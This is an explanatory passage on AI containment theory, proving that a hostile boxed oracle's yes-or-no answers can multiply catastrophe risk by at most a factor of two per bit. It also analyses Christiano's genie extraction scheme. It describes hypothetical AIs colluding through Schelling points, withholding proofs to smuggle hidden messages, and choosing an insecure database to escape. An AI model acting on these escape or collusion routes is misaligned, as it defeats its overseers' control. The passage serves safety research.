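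It also examined an earlier idea of Wentworth's, which translates utilities into probabilities so that maximising utility is the same as minimising the number of bits needed to describe outcomes in a suitable code. The translation is sound, but these "bits" are just units of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits. Limiting the number of answers therefore can't cap the number of bits in this sense.

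Later in 2023 the survey's writers listed six conditions that a utility-based measure should meet, including that it should not depend on the units of utility and should be zero when expected utility is unchanged. They proved that only rescaled versions of expected utility meet all six, so such a measure adds no new information. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops one of the conditions. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would have produced a result at least as good, measured by relative entropy, a standard gauge of how far one distribution is from another.

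Relative entropy depends on which distribution comes first. With the new distribution first, an oracle that can at most double any probability causes at most one bit of optimisation, so the one-bit claim holds. The published formula puts the default distribution first, which makes turning a fifty-fifty chance into a certainty count as infinite optimisation.

Using only rankings also has a drawback. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking of states gives no natural way to add up how well a process did over time. One can only pick out a quantile, such as its worst or median moment. The probability version avoids this problem if the target is an event over the whole period, such as "a catastrophe happens at some point this year".

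More recent work mostly does without bits. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an optimiser by a power k that starts at zero, where it leaves the prior distribution alone. As k grows without limit, the optimiser concentrates all the probability on the outcomes it values most. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, gives outcome x the probability

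p(x) e^(k g(x)) / Σ p(y) e^(k g(y)),

where p is the prior and g(x) is the value the optimiser places on x.

Their k does not convert into bits at a fixed rate. With k set to 1, a Boltzmann optimiser that values one outcome at 1 and all others at 0 raises that outcome's probability from 50% to 73%, which is about 0.55 bits, or from 0.1% to 0.27%, which is about 1.44 bits. For a Boltzmann optimiser whose values run from 0 to 1, keeping k below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees that no outcome's probability more than doubles. Their general definition doesn't guarantee this, because it also allows an optimiser that always picks its favourite outcome as soon as k is above zero.

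Cross and colleagues focus mainly on unlimited power. In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction and agrees with its human designers about three of the four possible settings. It places the highest value on the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With enough power, it makes the crash certain. If all four settings start out equally likely, one bit of optimisation could raise the chance of a crash from 25% to at most 50%. The paper recommends designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilisers, which choose from the top share of the available actions instead of just taking the best one. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top half makes no action more than twice as likely as a random choice would.

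Oberman measures power by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. If a fraction ε of people's behaviour follows an adviser's messages, the adviser can change the probability of any event by at most ε in a single step. This limits how much the adviser can add to a risk, whereas the one-bit claim limits the factor by which the adviser can multiply it.

For rare catastrophes, the limit based on total variation is far looser than the limit based on doublings. If an adviser influences one action in a thousand, total variation allows a one-in-a-billion risk to rise to about one in a thousand, an increase of nearly 20 bits. For a yes-or-no oracle compared with a coin flip, total variation allows a rise of up to 50 percentage points, so a 1% risk could become 51%, while the doubling limit allows it to reach only 2%.

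## Why one yes-or-no answer can at most double the risk

The doubling limit follows from a few lines of elementary probability. The proof doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and the limit holds even for an oracle that knows everything about the world, including how every future coin toss will land.

### The proof for one answer

Suppose the operators have settled on a question and will hear yes or no. Whether a given catastrophe happens, such as an event that kills at least a million people within the next year, may depend on many things the operators don't know, including undiscovered physics, the weather and their colleagues' moods. A state of the world is a full description of all these things.

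Let D0 be the event that the catastrophe follows if the operators hear no, and D1 the event that it follows if they hear yes. The state of the world determines whether each event occurs before the operators hear the answer. Hopefully, in most states neither answer leads to the catastrophe. In some states only one answer does, and in others both do.

Let a fair coin answer first. It says no half the time and yes half the time, whatever the state of the world, so the baseline risk is

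r = ½ P(D0) + ½ P(D1).

Now let a hostile oracle answer, one that can see the state of the world and picks the worse word. If the state lies outside both D0 and D1, neither word leads to the catastrophe and the oracle is powerless. The catastrophe can therefore happen only in states that belong to D0, to D1 or to both, and

P(D0 or D1) = P(D0) + P(D1) − P(D0 and D1) ≤ P(D0) + P(D1) = 2r.

The subtraction corrects for counting the states that belong to both events twice. Dropping it can't make the total smaller, and the resulting inequality is called the union bound.

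Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states of the world. Answering no causes the catastrophe in 40 of them, so P(D0) is 0.4%, and answering yes causes it in 160, so P(D1) is 1.6%. The coin gives the catastrophic answer in half of each group on average, or 20 + 80 = 100 states, so the baseline risk is 1%. A hostile oracle says no in the 40 states and yes in the 160. If the two groups don't overlap, it causes the catastrophe in 200 states, so the risk is 2%. It can do no harm of this kind in the other 9,800, so it may as well give good answers there to keep its reputation.

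If the groups overlap, the oracle gains less, because in some states the catastrophe would have happened anyway. In the table, the coin's risk stays at 1% while the overlap varies. The last column shows the risk when a perfectly informed oracle wants to prevent the catastrophe.

| States in which both answers are fatal | Risk with a hostile oracle | Risk with a well-meaning oracle |
|---|---|---|
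| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

In every row, the two risks add up to 2%, twice the coin's risk. A hostile oracle can therefore add exactly as much risk as a well-meaning one could remove. If a hostile oracle can't make a catastrophe more likely by answering a question, a well-meaning one can't make it less likely, although its answer may be useful in other ways.

To reach the full 2%, the oracle must also recognise every state in which a no is more dangerous than a yes. If it knew only the two probabilities, it would cause the most harm by always saying yes, and the risk would be 1.6%. If it could recognise half of those 40 states, and a yes was harmless in them, the risk would be 1.8%. The oracle needs no such knowledge when one of the answers is always harmless. For example, if a no is always safe and a yes is fatal in 2% of states, always saying yes doubles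 the coin's 1% risk.

The factor of two also follows from comparing the oracle with a fair coin. Whatever answer the oracle would give, the coin gives the same one half the time, and everything afterwards then happens just as it would have with the oracle. So a catastrophe is at least half as likely with the coin as with the oracle. A forum reader explained a related theorem using an online game, where anything a brilliant player can make happen by pressing keys also has some chance of happening when someone presses keys at random. With one press and two keys, that chance is at least half the brilliant player's.

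This second argument also shows why a long chain of consequences doesn't let the oracle more than double the risk. A yes may lead to a new law, the law to a new industry, and the industry to a disaster that only the oracle foresaw. But the oracle chose only the yes, and the coin would have started the same chain half the time.

### What the proof assumes

The first premise is that people outside the box can distinguish only two outputs. If they also react to silence, it counts as a third output, so the coin must be replaced by a random draw among three outputs, and the oracle can be up to three times as risky as that draw.

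The operators must also fix the question before the oracle can influence it. D0 and D1 belong to a particular question, so an oracle that could choose its question would be choosing among many such pairs. If it can pick one of 512 questions and then answer it, it has 1,024 options, or ten bits. Operators can give up some of this control without noticing, for instance by rewording a question and asking again because the first answer looked wrong. The oracle has then given two answers, and n answers can multiply the risk by up to 2^n.

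The third premise is that running the machine does no harm by itself. If it might, the extra risk has to go on top. Let h be the probability that the machine causes the catastrophe by some other route, such as a signal through its power supply or the theft of its code. The total risk is then at most

2r + h.

With r at 1% and h at 0.5%, the limit is 2.5%. If the operators choose a much safer question, with r at one in a million, the limit falls only to about 0.5%, nearly all of it from h. Once r is much smaller than h, improving the box would do more good than finding safer questions.

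The comparison also requires people to treat the coin's answer as they would treat the oracle's, so they must not know which one they are getting, just as patients in a medical trial must not know whether they are taking the drug or a sugar pill. If the operators knew that an instruction to start an experiment came from a coin flip, they would ignore it, and the baseline risk would look far too low. Trust in the oracle therefore raises the baseline. If nobody acts on the answer, the risk is the same whether it is yes or no, and the more faithfully people follow it, the more the futures after a yes and after a no can differ.

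The proof holds whatever the oracle wants and however clever it is. With a yes-or-no answer, the operators need only judge how people would react to each word. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. That is a harder judgement, because it means guessing what a superintelligence could achieve with a given number of characters.

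### A coin is not an honest oracle

"At most double" is easy to misread as a comparison with a truthful answer. Suppose technicians have treated a sample of a dangerous virus and ask the oracle whether the virus is inactive. If the answer is yes, they will take the sample out of containment, and if it is no, they will destroy it. There is a 2% chance that the virus is still active, in which case removing the sample from containment will start a pandemic.

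An honest oracle says no whenever the virus is active, so it never causes the pandemic. If a coin flip decides the answer, it is yes half the time, and the risk is 1%. A hostile oracle says yes whenever the virus is active, which makes the risk 2%. This is twice the coin flip's risk, the maximum under the proof. But a technician who wants to know how much damage a lie could do has to compare 2% with the honest oracle's risk of zero. No multiple of zero equals 2%, so the proof's factor of two doesn't limit this increase.

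Honesty doesn't always bring the risk to zero either. A commenter on Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a forum post about getting useful answers from an untrustworthy AI, imagined giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. If Watt had asked an oracle whether the plant would produce more power than his engines, the true answer would have been yes, but a one-bit answer couldn't also have warned him about the radioactivity.

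For some questions, honesty doesn't determine the answer, because the answer affects what happens. Suppose people ask whether a certain bank will fail this month. If they hear yes, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. If they hear no, they will leave their money there and the bank will survive. Both answers come true, so an oracle that never lies can still choose whether the bank fails. Neither answer is true if people would prevent an accident they were warned about, but would grow careless and cause it if told that all is well. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The coin baseline has the advantage of making sense for every question, even one with no true answer.

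Operators can sometimes rule out a false yes by having a program check the oracle's evidence. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a theorem checker that reports whether it received a correct proof and then discards the proof. The post adds that the same arrangement works for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly confirm a yes given the right evidence. The oracle can still easily produce a false no by withholding the evidence.

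How the operators frame the question therefore matters. Suppose they fear that their control software for a chemical plant might open a valve at the wrong moment. They could ask whether any sequence of inputs makes it do so, and run the software after a no. A hostile oracle that knew of such a sequence would not reveal it, and the operators would start a dangerous plant. They could instead ask for a proof, below some fixed length, that the software never opens the valve at the wrong moment, and run it only after a yes. The worst the oracle could then do with its answer is withhold a proof and keep a safe plant idle. The theorem might still not capture everything the operators meant by "safe", because the checker confirms only what they wrote down.

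### Questions with high stakes on either answer

The simplest way to make one bit deadly is to connect it to a weapon. If a yes sets off a doomsday device and a no does nothing, the probability of disaster after a yes, P(D1), is 100%, and the probability after a no, P(D0), is zero. Choosing the answer by coin flip gives a 50% chance of the end of the world, and a hostile oracle makes it certain. The oracle has only doubled the risk, as the limit allows, but the result is still catastrophic. Limiting message length therefore can't guarantee safety, because the effect of even a single bit depends on what people have connected to it.

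Adding weapons doesn't give the oracle more bits, just as putting a better prize behind one of two buttons doesn't make the choice between them more than one bit. A commenter on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 post by the forum writer dr s, made the same point that someone who controls a button that opens many doors at once chooses between only two futures.

In practice, people would try to avoid such connections by asking abstract questions. A commenter in an older forum discussion about oracles designed to change the world as little as possible explained why this may not work. Suppose researchers ask whether a certain Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, ever halts. The oracle can see that the machine halts and that somebody built it so that halting would prove a theorem. The theorem is the missing step towards new physics, which makes a new source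 of energy possible, and people's use of that energy leads to one of several very different futures. Refusing to answer would probably be worse, because the researchers would learn how much the answer mattered. If the oracle switched itself off, that would also affect the future, since its builders would then try a different AI.

This is a serious difficulty for an oracle told to change nothing, because every option it has changes the world. The doubling limit still holds when no option is harmless. Suppose a yes leads to a catastrophe in 3% of states, through the new technology, and a no in 1%, through whatever the researchers do instead. The coin's risk is then 2%, and no oracle's risk can exceed 4%. An honest oracle would have to say yes, because the machine does halt, so its risk would be 3%, which is higher than the coin's.

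Weather and many other systems are chaotic, so a tiny disturbance today can change what happens months from now. A commenter under *How to safely use an optimizer* suggested that an oracle able to predict such effects might say "yes" only because the sound of that word, unlike the sound of "no", would eventually set off a disaster. The commenter thought that even one maliciously chosen bit might substantially increase the chance of doom, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work.

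The proof covers this case because it already assumes an oracle that foresees everything. If the two words lead to two unrelated futures, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the oracle can choose the worse of the two. The chance that at least one of them contains the catastrophe is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%,

just under double. Whether that is a substantial increase depends on how dangerous an ordinary future is. And if the oracle can't predict the chaos, its choice of word gives it no control over this kind of disaster.

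The questions people would most want to ask an oracle are also the ones where a bad answer could do the most harm. Someone might ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Suppose the first policy fails in 20% of states, the second fails in 30%, and they never fail in the same state. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a 25% chance of failure. A well-meaning oracle that knew the state would always name a policy that works, reducing the risk to zero. A hostile one would name the failing policy whenever there was one, raising the risk to 50%. Anyone who follows the answer in the hope of the first result also risks the second, unless they have an independent reason to trust the answer.

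### The choice between two databases

The comments under Fischer's post include a public argument about what one bit from a hostile AI can do. Fischer wanted long answers, such as designs for machines or computer programs, from an AI that might be hostile. He proposed accepting any answer that is good enough and also meets a random condition that only a small share of possible answers meet. The AI can't know in advance which answers the condition will allow. If dangerous answers are very rare among the good ones, the condition will almost certainly rule out all the dangerous answers and still leave some good ones.

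Suppose there are a trillion good answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the condition leaves exactly two. The oracle can then make a one-bit choice between those two. A random good answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, so the chance that at least one of the two is dangerous is at most two in a billion. Fischer's proof uses the same union bound as the proof for yes and no.

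The writer Gwern objected that dangerous answers are not rare. Fischer had reasoned that a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise and must therefore be rare among good answers. Gwern replied that a plan can be disastrous because of something it leaves out, and that there are far more ways to build an insecure computer system than a secure one. In his story, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer and check the result carefully. The oracle has no hostile intention, but nobody has asked it to think about passwords. The plan stores its data, including copies of the oracle, in MongoDB, a widely used database, and nobody sets a password. Within hours, strangers find the database and copy the oracle. By the next day, thousands of people are downloading a version without its safety training.

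Fischer answered that such accidents are much easier to prevent than the schemes of a superintelligent enemy. The operators could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different one. Gwern was not convinced that people would do so, given how readily they have connected AI systems to the internet. He then changed the story so that the oracle uses one bit maliciously, when it chooses between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, a rival database with safer default settings. Its chance of escaping is zero with PostgreSQL and close to 100% with MongoDB, so it picks MongoDB every time. The reviewers find nothing wrong, because there are good arguments for either database.

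The hostile oracle's one-bit answer has doubled the risk, from about 50% to near certainty. The baseline is about 50% because a coin flip would have picked MongoDB half the time. Choosing PostgreSQL would have carried no risk, but that is the choice an oracle with good intentions might have made, not the baseline.

Another commenter replied that the oracle in this story is using much more than one bit, because it is writing a whole plan and has found the one decision where a respectable-looking option lets it out, rather than being given a choice between two databases. Suppose the plan contains 1,024 design decisions and the oracle may corrupt any one of them in either of two ways. That makes 2,048 possible corrupted plans, so choosing among them takes 11 bits. If exactly one leads to escape, a random draw picks it with a probability of about 0.05%, whereas an oracle with a free choice picks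 it every time. Under Fischer's scheme, a one-bit oracle would choose between two of these plans, picked at random. The chance that the two include the one that leads to escape is about 0.1%, double the chance with a single random draw.

The reply is right about how many bits the oracle in the story uses, but it doesn't resolve Gwern's worry about base rates. Suppose 40% of all good plans contain a leak that would let the oracle out. If the oracle can choose between two plans picked at random, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A malicious oracle can therefore use its one bit to raise the risk by 24 percentage points, but the risk was already intolerable at 40%.

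Operators might also ask the oracle directly which of the two databases to use. Because the question seems routine, they might estimate the risk at 0.1% for either answer and conclude that a hostile oracle could raise it to 0.2% at most. But if one database is as bad as Gwern supposes, the oracle can choose it and make an escape almost certain, with a probability about 500 times the limit they calculated. Their limit is wrong because they doubled an estimate that was far too low. An oracle that understands computer security better than its operators will be able to identify which of their routine questions are dangerous.

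Christiano accepted a similar condition in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* His scheme was meant to give the genie no influence over which solution its owner received, but he warned that this would not help if ordinary solutions were already deadly, for example if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity. Fischer limited his method to goals that most good answers would achieve safely, and one of his readers doubted that any plan ambitious enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would qualify. Taking choices away from the oracle protects people only if a random choice would have been safe enough. A hostile answer can at most double the risk of answering by coin flip, which raises a risk of one in a million to no more than two in a million but could raise a risk of 40% to 80%.

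## How the bound grows when questions are repeated

A single yes-or-no answer rarely justifies building an oracle, so its operators will want to ask more questions. The full sequence of the oracle's answers is called the transcript. Each answer doubles the number of possible transcripts, so n answers allow 2^n. A hostile oracle can therefore multiply the baseline risk by up to 2^n, and after a few dozen questions that limit is usually too high to be useful.

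### The proof for n answers

The proof for one answer needs only small changes. For each possible transcript t, let D_t be the event that the catastrophe follows if the operators hear exactly those answers. If a fair coin gives all the answers, every transcript has probability 1/2^n whatever the state of the world, so the baseline risk for the whole series is

r = (1/2^n) × Σ P(D_t).

A hostile oracle that foresees everything can cause the catastrophe only in states that belong to at least one of these events, and the union bound gives

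P(at least one D_t) ≤ Σ P(D_t) = 2^n × r.

The proof still holds if the operators choose each question after hearing the earlier answers, because D_t covers everything that follows from a transcript, including later questions. The comparison with coin tosses also still works, because n tosses match the oracle's transcript with probability 1/2^n.

If the baseline risk for the whole series is one in a million, five answers raise the limit to 32 in a million, ten to about 0.1%, and fifteen to about 3.3%. At twenty answers, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the risk.

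An oracle can reach the limit in some cases. Suppose a safety system fails only if ten switches match a secret random code, and the operators set each switch according to one of the oracle's answers. Coin tosses would match the code once in 1,024 attempts on average, while an oracle that knows the code can match it every time. Most real series of questions are probably much less dangerous because many of the answers don't affect the outcome, though the operators may not be able to tell which ones do.

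### Spelling out a text with yes-or-no questions

A patient user can get a design, a proof or a computer program from a yes-or-no oracle by asking for it one bit at a time. Computers store text as a string of bits, usually eight to a character for plain English. The user asks whether the first bit of the text is a 1, then whether the second bit is, and so on to the end. A text of about 1,000 characters, or a kilobyte, takes about 8,000 questions.

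Those 8,000 answers allow 2^8,000 possible transcripts, a number with 2,409 digits. No realistic baseline risk stays small when multiplied by that number. Getting the page one bit at a time takes longer, but it gives the oracle as much freedom as printing the page all at once. Limiting each answer to one bit does not limit the total number of bits, and a malicious user could extract a plan for seizing power the same way an honest user extracts a cure.

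### Christiano's extraction method

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposed a scheme meant to get long texts out of hostile genies without giving them this freedom. The owner wants a proof of a theorem, written as a string of 0s and 1s. The owner puts each question to a new genie, then frees that genie if the filter reports success and destroys it if the filter reports failure.

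The owner starts by finding out how long the proof will be. The first genie has to find a proof one digit long, the second a proof two digits long, and so on until a genie succeeds.

The owner then works out the digits one at a time. The next genie has to find a proof of the right length that begins with 0. The owner writes down 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, because a proof of that length exists and must begin with one or the other. Each later genie has to find a proof of that length that begins with the digits so far followed by a 0. At the end the owner has the shortest proof the genies could find, or the alphabetically first if there are several of that length.

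This takes two questions per digit, one for the length and one for the digit itself. Suppose the shortest proofs the genies can find are 0110, 1010 and 1011. The middle column of the table shows what happens if all the genies do their best. The last column shows what happens if they want the owner to receive 1011, perhaps because it contains a hidden message, and are willing to withhold proofs.

| Genie | All genies do their best | The genies collude to deliver 1011 |
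|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Length 1, 2 or 3? No | Length 1, 2 or 3? No |
| 4 | Length 4? Yes | Length 4? Yes |
| 5 | Begins with 0? Yes | Begins with 0? No (withheld) |
| 6 | Begins with 00? No | Begins with 10? Yes |
| 7 | Begins with 010? No | Begins with 100? No |
| 8 | Is it 0110? Yes | Is it 1010? No (withheld) |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

If every genie does its best to find a proof, the reports depend only on which proofs the genies can find. Eight yes-or-no answers could produce 256 different transcripts, but only one can then occur, regardless of what the genies want the owner to read. Christiano claimed that the genies would have "exactly zero influence" over the choice of solution, in a sense he found hard to make precise.

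The method is slow but far faster than searching without a genie. Finding a proof of 100 binary digits takes 200 questions, while an unaided search might have to check 2^100 strings, or about 10^30.

A faster version needs only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion digits, where the slow one would need two trillion. To find the proof's length, the owner first asks for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, and each answer halves the range of possible lengths. Forty such questions are enough to find the length, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

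The other 40 questions narrow the choice among proofs of that length. The owner adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If there are a million proofs, one condition leaves about 500,000, two leave 250,000, and twenty leave about one. The owner uses repeated halving again to find the largest number of conditions that a genie can still satisfy. The last genie's proof then goes through the filter in full, because it should be the only one left.

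A commenter objected that so few answers can't identify the alphabetically first proof. Christiano agreed, and said the owner gets a randomly chosen proof instead, which would work just as well.

Another reader suggested a shortcut: asking one genie for a solution and a proof that no shorter solution exists. Christiano replied that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could show their proof was the shortest. Checking every shorter string is possible in principle, but a commenter put the practical limit at around 70 bits. So if a genie claims that it couldn't find a shorter proof, nobody can show that it is lying, and the scheme has to make lying unattractive to the genie instead.

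### How the genies could coordinate

The last column of the table requires eight genies to work together although they never meet. Yudkowsky objected that they could do so by predicting one another. Each genie knows the others are in a similar position, so they can all look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that people who can't communicate all choose it. He added that the genies wouldn't need to share a goal, as long as each expected to do better by coordinating.

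A commenter suggested that the Schelling point might be the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. Each genie could follow this rule knowing nothing about the others except that they follow it too. The genie submits a valid proof if the harmful proof fits the question, and otherwise submits nothing. In the table, only genies 5 and 8 have to withhold a proof they could have supplied.

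The faster version is no better protected. Suppose there are a million proofs and the genies agree to fail whenever the owner imposes more than two random conditions. The owner will conclude that only about four proofs exist and will stop at two conditions. But about 250,000 proofs satisfy both, and the last genie can send any of them. Only a few genies need to accept punishment to give the last one nearly 18 bits of choice and a trillion digits in which to use it.

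Christiano replied that the scheme had never relied on keeping the genies apart. They could talk as much as they liked, as long as each cared most about its own release. A supporter argued that the genies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both would do better if neither did. He said each genie would rather have everybody answer honestly than have everybody collude and be destroyed.

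Christiano also questioned what a bargain between genies with different goals could mean. If one genie wants paperclips and another wants to save lives, he saw no way to say that losing ten paperclips is a small loss compared with saving ten lives.

A commenter replied that genies that want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons might agree to release an AI that makes some of each. Each genie would get less than it would by ruling the world alone, but perhaps more than it would lose through its punishment. Christiano accepted that this would defeat the scheme if it were possible. He needed genies that would value a reward now above ruling the world later, and suggested goals such as making the first paperclip as soon as possible.

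Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought the elaborate questioning added nothing. If the genies' incentives make them honest, the owner could ask one of them for the shortest proof it can find. If the incentives fail, the genies will choose the final text together, just as a single genie would have. Christiano answered that the questioning makes the incentives simple. Since the filter rules out false successes, the owner only has to make the genies want to succeed and never has to catch one lying.

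This seems right, but the scheme still depends entirely on the genies' preferences. Even the supporter who had used the prisoner's dilemma doubted that a real AI would have the required preferences. An AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment, and it would then prefer taking over to being released.

Christiano's first correction to the post concerned its logic. He compared his argument with one about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both always brings a thousand dollars more than taking the closed box alone. Yet players who leave the thousand behind are the ones who find the million. Christiano believed that a rational AI would leave the thousand behind, so he could not assume that a rational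 genie would always take the option that looks better once everything else is fixed. He also couldn't rule out that an AI would refuse a reward because it suspected that it was a simulation and that the real reward depended on the simulated AI's refusal.

In April 2012 the forum writer Wei Dai took the argument further with a thought experiment, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An AI that wants paperclips controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. It has control only because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap. Each would then have had a 50% chance of getting 10^20 of what it wanted, instead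 of a 50% chance of getting 10^10.

Readers of the thought experiment disagreed about whether the paperclip-maker should hand over control, and some changed their minds more than once. If it should, the genie scheme could fail for the same reason. A genie might commit to a joint plan before it knows which question it will get, and therefore whether it will have to make a sacrifice.

In the table, honest answers free three genies out of eight, and collusion frees two. Joining the plan reduces a genie's chance of release from 37.5% to 25% if it doesn't yet know its question. Most of the genies would be destroyed even without collusion. A genie should still refuse if it cares only about release and no later escape can make up for losing it. It may accept if it gives even moderate weight to what a harmful proof would achieve.

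Christiano replied to Wei Dai, "This scheme doesn't work." He thought the problem as he had stated it was too vague to have a proper solution. He was still thinking about a version of Wei Dai's puzzle the following year, according to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which describes ideas he and a colleague developed at a workshop in September 2013.

The discussion also produced some possible repairs. Christiano had considered destroying all information about what an AI wanted, so that no later AI could repay it for a sacrifice, but the only methods he could think of involved running the AI on a quantum computer. A commenter suggested giving the genies directly opposed goals or asking only questions with a single correct answer. The second idea is safer because colluding genies can only deliver proofs that exist. If there is only one, they can withhold it but can't replace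 it with another. But a theorem usually has many proofs, and a disease may have many cures.

The scheme's failure removes the best-known argument that a long series of answers from hostile machines could be safe because the machines had no reason to cheat. It doesn't affect the 2^n limit, which already assumes that all the answers serve a single hostile plan.

### When risks add instead of multiply

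What people do with the answers gives more reason for hope. Suppose operators ask one question in each window, a fixed period such as a month. Suppose also that if a coin flip replaced the AI's answer in any window, the risk of a catastrophe in that window would be at most b, whatever had happened before.

The proof for one answer then applies to each window separately, so a hostile oracle can raise the risk in that window to at most 2b. The world gets through one window with a probability of at least 1 − 2b, and through n of them with a probability of at least (1 − 2b)^n. The total risk is therefore at most

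1 − (1 − 2b)^n ≤ 2nb.

With b at 0.1%, ten questions carry a total risk of at most 1.98%, and a hundred carry at most 18.1%. The simple formula 2nb gives 2% and 20%, which is close enough for most purposes. The 2^n limit is useless here because a coin's risk over ten windows is just under 1%, and 1,024 times that is far more than 100%. Both limits are correct, so operators can use the lower one, but it depends on the condition about b.

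An early answer can break that condition without doing any harm in its own window. Suppose a laboratory first asks whether to work on viruses next. If the answer is no, it will work on batteries and ask a question about them with a baseline risk of 0.1%. If it is yes, the laboratory will ask whether a virus sample is safe to handle. A yes to that second question carries a 20% chance of a pandemic and a no carries none, so the baseline risk of the virus question is 10%.

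If a coin answers both questions, the laboratory is equally likely to end up with either project, and the total risk is

½ × 0.1% + ½ × 10% = 5.05%.

A hostile oracle answers yes to both questions. The first answer harms nobody that month, but the second brings the risk to 20%. That is 3.96 times the risk if coin flips had chosen the answers, close to the maximum factor of four for two answers. Someone who set b at 0.1% after looking only at the battery question would have expected a total risk of at most 0.4%.

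The average risk of the second question, 5.05%, would also have misled the operators, because doubling it gives 10.1%, about half of what the oracle achieved. To be safe, b must be at least as high as the risk of the most dangerous question that earlier answers could lead to, which here is 10%.

Operators can remove this danger by writing down all their questions in advance and rejecting the risky ones. But the condition can still fail if people combine the answers afterwards, as with the ten switches. It can also fail if years of correct answers lead people to act on what the oracle says without checking it, which raises the risk from a bad answer even if the questions never change.

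Facts hidden from the operators cause a less obvious difficulty. Suppose a disaster happens in the second month only if the oracle's two answers match a secret two-digit binary code. After the first answer, the operators would estimate the chance that a coin completes the code at one in four, because the first digit might be wrong. Doubling this gives a limit of 50%. But if the oracle knew the code from the start, it gave the right first digit and will give the right second one, so the disaster is certain. The true baseline for the second month was one in two, because the first digit was right. "Whatever has happened before" must therefore include everything the oracle knew when it gave its earlier answers.

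If earlier answers can't change the danger in later windows, the total risk stays below 2nb whatever hidden knowledge the oracle has, even if it foresaw every window at the start. This is because the union bound adds the risks across windows just as it adds them across the two answers.

### Memory resets and separate copies

Wiping the oracle's memory after every answer, or putting each question to a separate copy, helps somewhat because an oracle without memory can't build up information about its operators, learn which tactics worked on them or retaliate for something they did earlier. If its goal is limited to the current question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend, it also has no reason to give up a reward now to help a later copy.

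Genies can follow a joint plan without a shared memory. A genie asked for a proof that begins with 101 can tell from the question which digits the owner has already accepted. The operators also remember the earlier answers, which continue to affect what they do.

Identical copies of an oracle can predict each other's decisions without guessing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai considers two logically equivalent pieces of code, which always give the same output for the same input, even if they run on different machines with no connection between them. Because copies of an oracle are equivalent in this way, each can act on a common plan by working out what a copy of itself would do.

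Using oracles of different designs makes coordination harder but may not prevent it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents with different values in parts of a large universe that can't affect one another. An agent that cooperates gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere also cooperate, and this mutual cooperation may leave all of them better off. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents must settle on a compromise while unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Oracles with different goals would face the same uncertainty and might fail to agree, but that possibility is a weak basis for a safety argument.

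The 2^n limit does not depend on how many machines give the answers. If people combine the answers, twenty copies that answer one question each allow as many transcripts as one oracle that answers twenty. If the copies instead advise twenty projects with unrelated dangers, the risks add, and they would still add if a single oracle with a perfect memory gave all the advice. Resets and copies are useful precautions, but the lower limit depends on keeping the consequences of the answers separate.

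### The same growth in statistics

Statisticians have studied the same problem with no hostile machine involved. A researcher who trains a model usually tests it on a holdout set, which is data not used in training. The first test gives a fair estimate of how well the model works. If the researcher then adjusts the model in response to the score, the new model depends partly on the holdout set, and testing it on that set again is no longer a fully independent check. After many rounds, the model may fit accidental features of the holdout set and score better on it than it would on new data.

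Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a limit on this effect with the same union bound. Suppose that for any analysis fixed in advance, the chance that the data will mislead the researcher is at most β. If the researcher first sees an output with |Y| possible values and then picks the analysis, the chance is at most

|Y| × β.

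An output of k bits can therefore multiply the risk by at most 2^k, and the factors from successive steps multiply together. The dataset corresponds to the unknown state of the world, the outputs to the transcript, and a misleading result to the catastrophe. The theorem requires no assumption about how the data arose or why the researcher chose a particular analysis, just as the oracle proof requires none about motives.

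Suppose a researcher estimates a model's accuracy by scoring it on a holdout set of 10,000 randomly chosen examples. For a model fixed in advance, a standard inequality puts the chance that the score is wrong by more than three percentage points at no more than about three in 100 million. Ten yes-or-no answers about the holdout set raise this limit to about three in 100,000, and twenty raise it to 3.2%. After 25 answers, the limit is above 100%.

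The researcher can make up for one more answer by adding about 385 examples, which is enough to halve the original chance of error. An oracle's operators have no comparable way to halve the baseline risk of a catastrophe each time they want to ask another question.

Dwork and colleagues also defined max-information, the maximum number of times that seeing an output can double the probability of any particular dataset. If an output has k bits of max-information, a bad event is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the output were drawn independently of the data. The bits add up from one step to the next, so each step multiplies the bound by its own factor.

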